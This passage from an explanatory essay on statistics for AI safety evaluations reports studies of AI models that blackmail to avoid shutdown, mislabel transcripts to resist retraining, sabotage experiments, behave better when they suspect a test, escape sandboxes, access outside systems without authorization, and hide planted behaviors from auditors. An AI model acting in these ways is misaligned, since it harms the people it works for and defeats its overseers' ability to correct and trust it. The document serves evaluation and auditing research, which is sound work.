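The rate falls sixteenfold across the three mailbox versions as the prompt reveals less. But making a scenario more realistic does not always lower the rate. Agents in real use act through tools, and the model chose harm far more often when it acted through a tool call than when it answered in a sentence.

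The 2.8% does not mean that the model refused the other 97.2% of the time. Jaipersaud and Creager split the harmful rate into two factors:

$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\Pr(\text{model reaches a decision})\times\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{decision}).$$

In the last version, 84% of the runs ended without either outcome. The model reached a decision in the other 16% or so, and about 17% of those decisions were harmful. A more capable model that always found the messages, and decided as this one did, would therefore do harm in about 17% of runs. This assumes that the runs with a decision are typical of the rest, which may not be true.

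The judge's errors also matter when the rate is this low. One of the researchers checked 30 mailbox runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 25. That is enough agreement to trust that most runs reached no decision, but not to trust the exact 2.8% rate.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers reported that chimps were forming sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded his own team's sessions with a chimp named Nim. He found that Nim's longest sequence, 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs they hoped to see.

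Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that scenario writers can cue a model in the same way. They object that the blackmail scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They think it reveals little about how common such behavior would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether the model would do the same in a less contrived setting.

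They also offer a more mundane explanation, that the model is following instructions. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A and then told that dessert B is better. It may waver between the two, and nobody would call that dangerous. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting itself down may be doing the same thing, and only the story in the prompt makes it alarming.

The evidence on this explanation is mixed. Without an assigned goal, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, as it would if it had been following instructions, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs. Jaipersaud and Creager found that the content of the harm affected Qwen's choices. They repeatedly asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, then turned its answers into two scales. Together the scales explained about 56% of the variation in its choices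 on held-out conflicts, compared with 23% for the goals alone and 30% for the harms alone. If the harm were only a cover story, its severity should not have made a difference.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack control conditions. The blackmail study had one, but it removed the model's motive and still blocked the alternatives to blackmail. A control that kept the motive and allowed an alternative would test their objection more directly.

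Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. It acknowledges that the prompts forced a choice between failure and harm, and that placing the affair next to the shutdown may have worked like a gun on the wall in a play, which the audience expects someone to fire. It describes the scenarios as unlikely and says it knows of no cases in real deployments. But it argues that such situations could arise, and that they become more likely as companies deploy more agents and give them more autonomy. On this view, the scenario shows what the model would do in such a situation.

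In the formula for the usage rate, the defense uses 96% as the probability of the behavior given the opportunity. But the scenario measures that probability only for opportunities with no honest option. Suppose one agent session in a million involves both a threat of replacement and a compromising secret, and an honest option exists in 99% of those. If models never blackmail when they have an honest option, the usage rate is about one in 100 million. If they blackmail in 10% of those cases, it is about one in 9 million, eleven times higher. In this example, the unmeasured rate of blackmail when an honest option exists affects the usage rate far more than the measured 96% does. Anthropic writes that models preferred ethical means when they had them, and the most useful addition to the study would be an estimate of how strong that preference is.

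At least one case from real use resembles the constructed scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The incident weakens the claim that such conduct occurs only in fictional scenarios, but it doesn't indicate how often agents do this.

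Lynch and colleagues also ran an experiment with the kind of controls critics ask for. A judge model read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, and had to label each one compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. In one version, the prompt said developers would use transcripts labeled non-compliant to train future models out of such behavior. In another, it said they would use transcripts labeled compliant for this.

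Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time in the first case and 16.7% in the second, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4% and 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the stated consequence caused the difference. Judges from other developers gave the wrong label at most 14.4% of the time in the first case, but the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. With a stricter definition of the two labels, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label.

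This establishes a cause much more firmly than a single transcript could. It doesn't show how often the behavior occurs in real use, because few real prompts are likely to explain so bluntly what a label will do.

### What behavior in one environment implies about another

Using a constructed scenario to predict behavior in real use assumes that what an agent does in one environment limits what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a theoretical paper, derives bounds on an agent's behavior in environments where nobody has observed it. The paper assumes that the agent is guided by a world model, an internal picture of what its actions lead to.

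A simplified example gives an idea of how such bounds arise. Suppose the email assistant always gives the answer for which it expects the higher user rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. It expects 0.6 for admitting that it can't send emails. It expects 0.1 for a false confirmation if the user checks the outbox, and some unknown rating $u$ if the user doesn't. When a share $q$ of users check, the assistant stays honest as long as

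$$0.1q+(1-q)u<0.6.$$

Suppose 80% of the users in the test check. The left side is then at most 0.28, so the assistant is honest whatever $u$ is, and its honesty provides no information about $u$. In the worst case, where $u=1$, the inequality holds only if $q$ is above 44%. If fewer than 44% of real customers check, the test results are consistent with both an assistant that never lies to them and one that always does. More runs of the same test would not help distinguish the two, but a test in which fewer users check would.

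Even this much prediction requires the strong assumptions that the tester knows what the assistant is trying to achieve, that the assistant always chooses the option it judges best, and that its expectations stay the same when the environment changes. A real model may be less predictable than the example, because language models sample their answers and a small change of wording can change how often a behavior occurs by orders of magnitude.

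### Evaluation awareness

Every test differs from real use in one respect, which is that it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition of that fact. If a model recognizes the test in a share $a$ of runs, the measured rate is

$$m=a\,r_{\text{test}}+(1-a)\,r_{\text{real}},$$

where $r_{\text{test}}$ is the rate in those runs and $r_{\text{real}}$ the rate in the others. In real use $a$ should be close to zero, so the rate should be close to $r_{\text{real}}$. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, the measured rate is too low. If it treats an obvious test as a story and plays the villain that the story seems to need, the measured rate is too high. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point with the example of an actor, whose conduct as a gangster on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home.

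Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it could be in either an evaluation or real deployment and asked it to work out which before acting. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, the model concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in real deployment 21.4% of the time, and did not decide in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it judged to be evaluations and 55.1% of those it judged to be real. Excluding the undecided runs, it attempted blackmail about 19% of the time, a third of the rate in the runs it judged to be real.

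That comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the behavior. Nobody assigned the beliefs at random, and a model already reasoning toward blackmail may be more likely to decide the situation is real. The question also changed the model's behavior, since even 55.1% is well below the rates of 86% and 96% without it.

In an experiment that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed the internal signals that represent evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Because the experiment changed awareness directly, it is better evidence that awareness can hide a behavior, though suppressing the signals may also change other things in the model.

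A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In a newer scenario from Lynch and colleagues, an agent objects to an experiment that it has to run on another AI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while the other eleven models took secret action in only one run in total. In 12 of its runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

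Training can change both how a model behaves and how often it recognizes that it is being tested. After OpenAI trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acts, the model's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might have contributed to the fall. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If those figures count every run in which the model recognized the test, the increase could explain only about two of the nearly 13 percentage points. But a model can recognize a test without saying so in its output, so the effect could be larger.

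The most extensive measurements come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read GPT-5.2's conversations and judge whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score its work. The replayed traffic in the table consists of real conversations for which GPT-5.2 wrote a new final answer.

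| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (a public coding benchmark) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

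The first column overstates how often the model is aware of a test during the task. Summerfield and colleagues had criticized earlier studies on the grounds that telling tests from real conversations when asked is different from knowing that one is in a test. The separate copies relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. But the other two columns come from the model's own reasoning during the task, and their rates in tests also differ from those in real traffic by factors of ten to more than a thousand. A rate measured in a test for scheming therefore comes from a model that often reasons in ways it almost never does with customers.

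### Checking predictions against real traffic

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a company can predict a model's misbehavior before releasing it. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. GPT-5 judged the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they applied the same judge to the new model's real answers and compared the rates with those they had predicted. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the results.

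Across 60 combinations of a kind of misbehavior and a model release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. A high correlation is easier to get because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as the previous model was about as accurate overall. But replaying was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates had changed by at least half.

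Replaying conversations also predicted changes in misbehavior better than a set of difficult test prompts did. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so they resemble the prompts that a search finds. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on the 13 larger changes that both covered. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the misbehavior would become more or less common in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about the rate expected by chance. Thirteen cases are few, but the result suggests that progress on prompts chosen for past failures is a poor guide to progress in real use.

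The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which removes differences in what users wrote. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay system and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A tester who uses realistic prompts can still be far off if the tools or settings around the model differ.

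Those differences are harder to avoid for agents, whose tools change files and contact other systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools for OpenAI's internal coding agents. They then showed another model a real and an imitated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, this judge picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model got access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool calls, the judge picked the imitation 49.5% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart.

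Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead of private ones. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave estimates of misbehavior rates that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more.

These results cover fairly common misbehavior in ordinary chat. The main study excluded business accounts, developer traffic and conversations with attached files, and generated only one answer per conversation. Williams and colleagues note that a replay of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The email tester's false confirmations are almost as rare, so she would still need to write conversations that fit her pattern. For a more common behavior, she could use the replay as a check, comparing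 the rate in her written conversations with the rate in real ones.

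## Weighing elicitation attempts that failed

The tester might replay thousands of real conversations, or ask a colleague to search again, and find no false confirmation either time. If the replayed conversations are a random sample, finding none puts an upper limit on the rate. The colleague's failed search is weak evidence that the behavior is absent unless someone knows how often the same search finds it in a model that has it.

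### Zero cases in a random sample

Suppose she replays 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and every answer is honest. As with repeated answers to one prompt, the 95% upper limit on the rate of dishonest answers, $p$, is about $3/n$ after $n$ honest answers, because $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives $p\approx-\ln(0.05)/n$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. For 1,000 conversations the limit is 0.3%, so there could still be 3,000 dishonest answers in a million conversations.

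This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in the medical journal *JAMA*, in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when a series of operations had no complications.

Saying that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3% requires a prior, a description of how plausible each rate was before the test. The limit alone doesn't support that claim, and it isn't a best guess of the rate. With no cases in the data, the prior matters a lot. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible gives an average estimate of 0.1% after 1,000 honest answers. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator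 Problems* recommends building the prior from what the researcher already knows, and warns that upper limits can backfire when people use them as cautious estimates in later decisions.

For example, suppose the current assistant is known to falsely confirm 0.2% of email requests, and a new version has given 1,000 honest answers. If the company compares the known 0.2% with the new version's upper limit of 0.3%, it will keep the old version. But under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, there is an 87% chance that the new version is better.

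### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an investigator model writes 10,000 prompts and none of them elicits the behavior. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the success rate, but at best this limit applies to the prompts that this investigator tends to write. If all 10,000 are variations on one role-play, they show very little about how the model responds to other kinds of prompts.

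It is more useful to ask how much likelier the failure is if the assistant lacks the behavior than if it has it. Call these hypotheses $H_0$ (lacks it) and $H_1$ (has it), and let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds the behavior when $H_1$ is true. If people read every apparent hit and discard the false ones, a search can only fail under $H_0$. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then

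$$\frac{\Pr(\text{fail}\mid H_1)}{\Pr(\text{fail}\mid H_0)}=\frac{1-d}{1}=1-d.$$

By Bayes' rule, each independent failure multiplies the odds of $H_1$ by this ratio. Starting from even odds, three independent failed searches with a detection rate of 60% reduce the odds to $0.4^3=0.064$, or a probability of $0.064/1.064=6\%$. With a detection rate of 10%, the odds are $0.9^3=0.729$ and the probability is 42%.

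| Detection rate of each search | After 1 failure | After 3 failures | After 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 49% | 47% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 60% | 29% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Ten failures of a search that finds the behavior 10% of the time when it is present are about as informative as one failure of a search that finds it 60% of the time.

The table starts from even odds that the assistant has the behavior. If the tester had started at 90%, three failed attempts, each with a 60% chance of eliciting the behavior if the assistant has it, would leave 37%. If she had started at 10%, they would leave 0.7%. She should therefore report the likelihood ratio as well as the final probability, so that readers with different starting points can calculate their own.

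"Has the behavior" also needs a definition, because the detection rate depends on it. A search might almost always find a type of request that the model answers with a false confirmation half the time, but almost never find a habit that appears in 1 in 10,000 answers. If the search found neither, the first would be very unlikely, but the probability of the second would barely change.

The detection rate $d$ is often unknown, though researchers can estimate it by planting a behavior in a model and running the search on that model. Uncertainty about $d$ weakens the evidence from failed attempts. Suppose the tester thinks that 60% and 10% are equally likely. Three failures then have an average probability of $(0.064+0.729)/2=0.40$ under $H_1$, which leaves a 28% chance that the assistant has the behavior. Using the average detection rate, 35%, would give 22%. The first figure is higher because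 the failures are also evidence that the detection rate is 10% rather than 60%.

### A hundred prompts from one expert

An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each after reading the answer to the last, has run one trial, because the prompts share an author, a theory about what might work and a set of habits. If the theory is wrong for this model, all the prompts will probably fail. Kaur calls counting them as separate trials the most likely way to misuse this kind of calculation in the evaluator's favor.

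Treating an expert's attempts as independent can produce a large error. Suppose the expert's whole campaign would find the behavior 60% of the time if the assistant has it. Someone who treats the campaign as a hundred independent trials with a 5% chance each would calculate a $0.95^{100}=0.006$ chance that they all fail and conclude, starting from even odds, that there is a 0.6% chance the assistant has the behavior. The correct figure is 29%, because the campaign would miss the behavior 40% of the time.

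Kaur defines an independent repetition as one that starts again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. A new seed may not be enough. Suppose an investigator model always finds a trigger in English and never finds one in Portuguese, and 60% of possible triggers are in English. Its detection rate is 60%, but if the first run fails, every later run will fail too. If the probability that a trigger exists starts at 50%, it falls to 29% after the first failure and stays there after two more. Three people with different languages and different ideas are a better test than three runs of one program.

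Kaur also shows that a good search can replace thousands of test prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of models with the problem and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure then cuts the odds of a problem by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 harmless answers if models with the problem gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. But if the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together would cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. These success rates are illustrative, and Kaur has not measured them for any real procedure.

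### What one success is worth

A success also has a likelihood ratio, the probability of a reported hit under $H_1$ divided by its probability under $H_0$. Suppose a search finds the behavior 60% of the time when it is there. If the search also reports a false hit on 1% of models without the behavior, one hit multiplies the odds of $H_1$ by 60, which raises a 50% probability to 98%. If it reports a false hit on 20% of them, one hit multiplies the odds by only 3, which raises a 50% probability to 75%.

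As with a judge's flags, false positives matter most when true positives are rare. *The First Positive* considers a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. The test has so far produced no false positives among 13,000 people. If its false-positive rate is truly zero, every positive result is real. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% are. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, in which case only about 1.7% would be real.

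The email tester avoided this problem by reading the answers, which makes the false-positive rate practically zero. The assistant claimed to have sent an email in 12 of 200 fresh answers, so the behavior certainly can occur. Failed searches cannot change that, but they are still evidence about whether there are other triggers and how often customers encounter them.

### When a clean benchmark outweighs one harmful answer

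Kaur's preprint, posted in July 2026, applies this reasoning to fixed lists of harmful prompts. It compares two exact harm rates. Under $H_1$ the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate $p_u$, and under $H_0$ at an acceptable rate $r p_u$, with $r$ usually set to one half. For $n$ independent prompts, the likelihood ratios of no harmful answers and of exactly one are

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^{n},\qquad \Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^{n-1}.$$

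The table gives both for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and $r=0.5$. A number below 1 favors the safer hypothesis.

| Elevated rate (the acceptable rate is half of it) | No harmful answers: multiply the odds by | One harmful answer: multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.133% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

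At an elevated rate of 0.133%, a clean run and one harmful answer are equally strong evidence, because the harmful answer multiplies the odds by about 1.41 and the clean run divides them by the same amount. The clean run shifts the odds more than the harmful answer at higher rates and less at lower ones. At 0.01%, for example, a clean run barely moves the odds, while one harmful answer nearly doubles them.

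The algebra is correct, but "a clean result outweighs one failure" is easy to misread. If the rate under $H_1$ is above about 0.27%, one harmful answer in 520 also favors the safer hypothesis. At 1%, we would expect about five harmful answers under $H_1$ and between two and three under $H_0$, so seeing only one is reassuring. The comparison then means only that seeing none is a bit more reassuring.

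The crossing point also depends on what rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the elevated one, the crossing point moves from 0.13% to about 0.25%. If acceptable means the model never gives a harmful answer, there is no crossing point, because a single confirmed case rules that hypothesis out. Nobody believes that the true rate must be one of two exact numbers, so the factors in the table are best read as rough magnitudes. Kaur, the sole author, works at APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions.

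### How many prompts a claim requires

Kaur turns the first formula around to find how many clean answers are needed to multiply the odds by some factor $\tau$ below 1:

$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

The result is a list of claims, ordered from weak to strong, with the number of prompts each requires. A sample of any size in which the behavior never appears gives an upper limit on its rate.

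| Claim after a clean run | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

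How strong the evidence must be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the evaluator should want a hundredfold reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe. If she can run at most 100,000 independent trials, she cannot halve the odds that the model has an elevated rate of harm when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for harms that rare, the field should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

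The column headings are rates the evaluator chose to compare, and a clean run doesn't establish any of them. After 458 clean answers, she can conclude that a 1% rate has become ten times less likely relative to a 0.5% rate, but not that the rate is 0.5% or that a 0.1% rate is ruled out.

Kaur calculated what eight public test suites could detect, using only their sizes and assumed harm rates. At a true rate of 1%, seven of the eight are large enough that a model would rarely pass cleanly by luck. At 0.1%, a model would pass AdvBench cleanly 59% of the time and StrongREJECT, with its 313 prompts, 73% of the time. These figures don't rank the suites by quality, because the suites measure different things. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and looks for needless refusals, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

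Comparing two models is harder. If one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the difference 23% of the time and HarmBench 19% of the time. SafetyBench, the largest with 2,100 questions, would detect it 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

### Prompts that come in families

These counts assume independent prompts. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them is likely to refuse the others. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect. If families have $m$ members and the results within a family have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is

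$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If prompts come in families of 25 and the correlation within a family is only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the members of a family always behaved alike, 520 prompts would give only as much as 21, and a run in which the behavior never appeared would limit its rate to about 13%, instead of the 0.57% for 520 independent prompts. Kaur cautions that the effective number is only an approximation, and recommends reporting a model that gives each family its own rate.

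Several responses to one prompt also form a family. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card reports the number of prompts, not responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anything from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses, but a reader cannot calculate it from the card.

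### How developers word their null results

In its summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." It had used almost the same sentence for Claude Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier. The statement could be true whether Anthropic had searched for an afternoon or a year. To weigh it, a reader needs to know how many independent attempts Anthropic made and how often such attempts find a critical jailbreak when one exists.

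OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 words a null result a little more narrowly, reporting that in cybersecurity testing two of the models "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" against hardened targets. The claim is limited to that kind of test and target, so it doesn't cover poorly defended systems. It also leaves open how often the same tests would have detected a model capable of such attacks.

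A failed elicitation attempt is more informative when the same test has elicited the behavior from other models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment. Most of the scenarios had no solution except to escape. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The older models serve as a positive control. Their results show that the scenarios can provoke the behavior, so the new model's low rate is some evidence that it is less prone to it.

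It is uncertain how much failed elicitation attempts on Mythos 5.2 show, because the model voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Kaur notes that if a target model notices tests and behaves differently, a detection rate measured on another model will be too high for it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post about the Mythos 5.2 system card, reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored high for test awareness that shaped a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior.

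Failed searches could be considerably weaker evidence if the model sometimes notices that it is being tested. Suppose a search detects a behavior 60% of the time in a model that has the behavior and never notices tests. If the target notices 43% of searches and always behaves well in those, the detection rate falls to 34%. Starting from a 50% chance that the target has the behavior, three failed searches then leave a 22% chance instead of 6%.

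An elicitation attempt can also fail because it leaves out the transcripts that contain the behavior. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The automated search it relied on had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. Scanning the original transcripts more thoroughly would not have found this incident, because it wasn't in them.

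Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the most explicit argument from a failure to find misalignment. It concludes that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Three of its four supporting claims concern what to expect given earlier models and the way Anthropic trained the current ones. The fourth is that such misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. The argument is close to Bayes' rule, with a prior from the first three claims and an update from the assessment. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects. Either would make the tests less likely to detect misalignment.

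### One conclusion from a hit and several misses

The email tester knows of one pattern, an earlier confirmation followed by a demand for a brief one, that causes about 40 false confirmations a day. She wants to know whether other patterns cause them too. Three colleagues who haven't seen her prompt each spend a day looking for a kind of request outside the pattern that draws a false confirmation at least 5% of the time, and all three fail. On copies of the assistant with planted triggers of that strength, such a search succeeds about 60% of the time. She also takes 10,000 random email requests from the logs, removes any that fit the known pattern, and gets an honest answer to each of the rest.

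She could report this to her manager:

The assistant can tell customers that it sent an email when it did not. In the one kind of conversation where we know this happens, it occurs in about 2% of answers, which probably means 40 cases a day but could mean 10 to 100. Three independent searches found no other strong trigger. If there was a 50% chance that one existed before the searches, that chance is now about 6%. Weaker tendencies are still possible, but a random sample of 10,000 other email requests contained no false claims, which limits the rate among such requests to 0.03%, or up to 600 cases a day.

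That limit is fifteen times the number of cases she knows about, so her data don't show that the known pattern is the main problem. With two million email requests a day, she would need a clean sample of about 150,000 to bring the limit down to 40.

The tester's report should also let somebody else redo the calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found just one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each harm category and says that most of them require only information the evaluator already has, but the tester's report can be shorter than that.

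| What to report | Three searches | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior tested for | A trigger outside the pattern that works at least 5% of the time | Any false confirmation outside the pattern |
| One trial | One person's whole search | One request with one answer |
| Trials and hits | 3 and 0 | 10,000 and 0 |
| Dependence between trials | No shared notes, but all three searched in English | Random draws from the logs |
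| Chance of a hit if the behavior is there | 60%, from planted triggers | The rate itself |
| False hits | A person reads every apparent hit | The same |
| Signs that the assistant noticed a test | Count them in the transcripts | Count them in the transcripts |
| Result | Odds multiplied by 0.064 | Rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence |
| Not covered | Other languages, weaker triggers | Requests that differ from those in the logs |

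The 60% detection rate is her least defensible number, because planted triggers may be easier to find than natural ones. If her colleagues' true detection rate is 10%, the 6% in her report should be 42%.

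## Measuring whether the search would have found the behavior

To defend the 60%, the tester needs to describe the positive control it came from, in which they ran the same search on copies of the assistant with planted triggers.

### Planting triggers in the email assistant

She asks a programmer who won't take part in the search to make 20 copies of the assistant. He trains each copy to give false confirmations in response to a different kind of request. He then samples fresh answers to check that the trigger works at least 5% of the time and that the copy otherwise behaves normally. Colleagues who don't know the triggers search each copy for a day, using the same tools and instructions as in the real search. They find 12 of the 20 triggers.

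With only 20 copies, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%. She had told her manager that three failed searches cut the chance of another strong trigger from 50% to about 6%. That figure would be 21% if the detection rate were 36%, and 0.7% if it were 81%. Reducing the typical error of the detection rate to five percentage points would take about 96 copies, at one person-day each. People also can't search the same copy twice, because they remember the answer. Researchers who want precise detection rates therefore use automated investigators.

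### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted, hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

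The researchers planted each behavior by two methods. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations written to elicit the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents describing PRISM-4 as behaving this way. The resulting models often admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. Supervised fine-tuning uses only answers that reveal nothing, while KTO also penalizes answers that admit the behavior. Combining the fourteen behaviors with two planting methods and two ways of training against admissions gives 56 models.

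The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write system prompts and hold conversations with the target, and in most setups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target model with each of 13 tool sets.

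| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and batches of answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of raw text completions | 58.0% |

In the three best setups, another model wrote up to 100 test inputs at a time and the investigator read all the results. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, using the same three techniques, success stayed at about 35%. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Some tools also made the search worse. Steering a model toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A detection rate therefore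 measures the whole search, including the investigator's habits, and the control has to be repeated whenever the investigator or its tools change.

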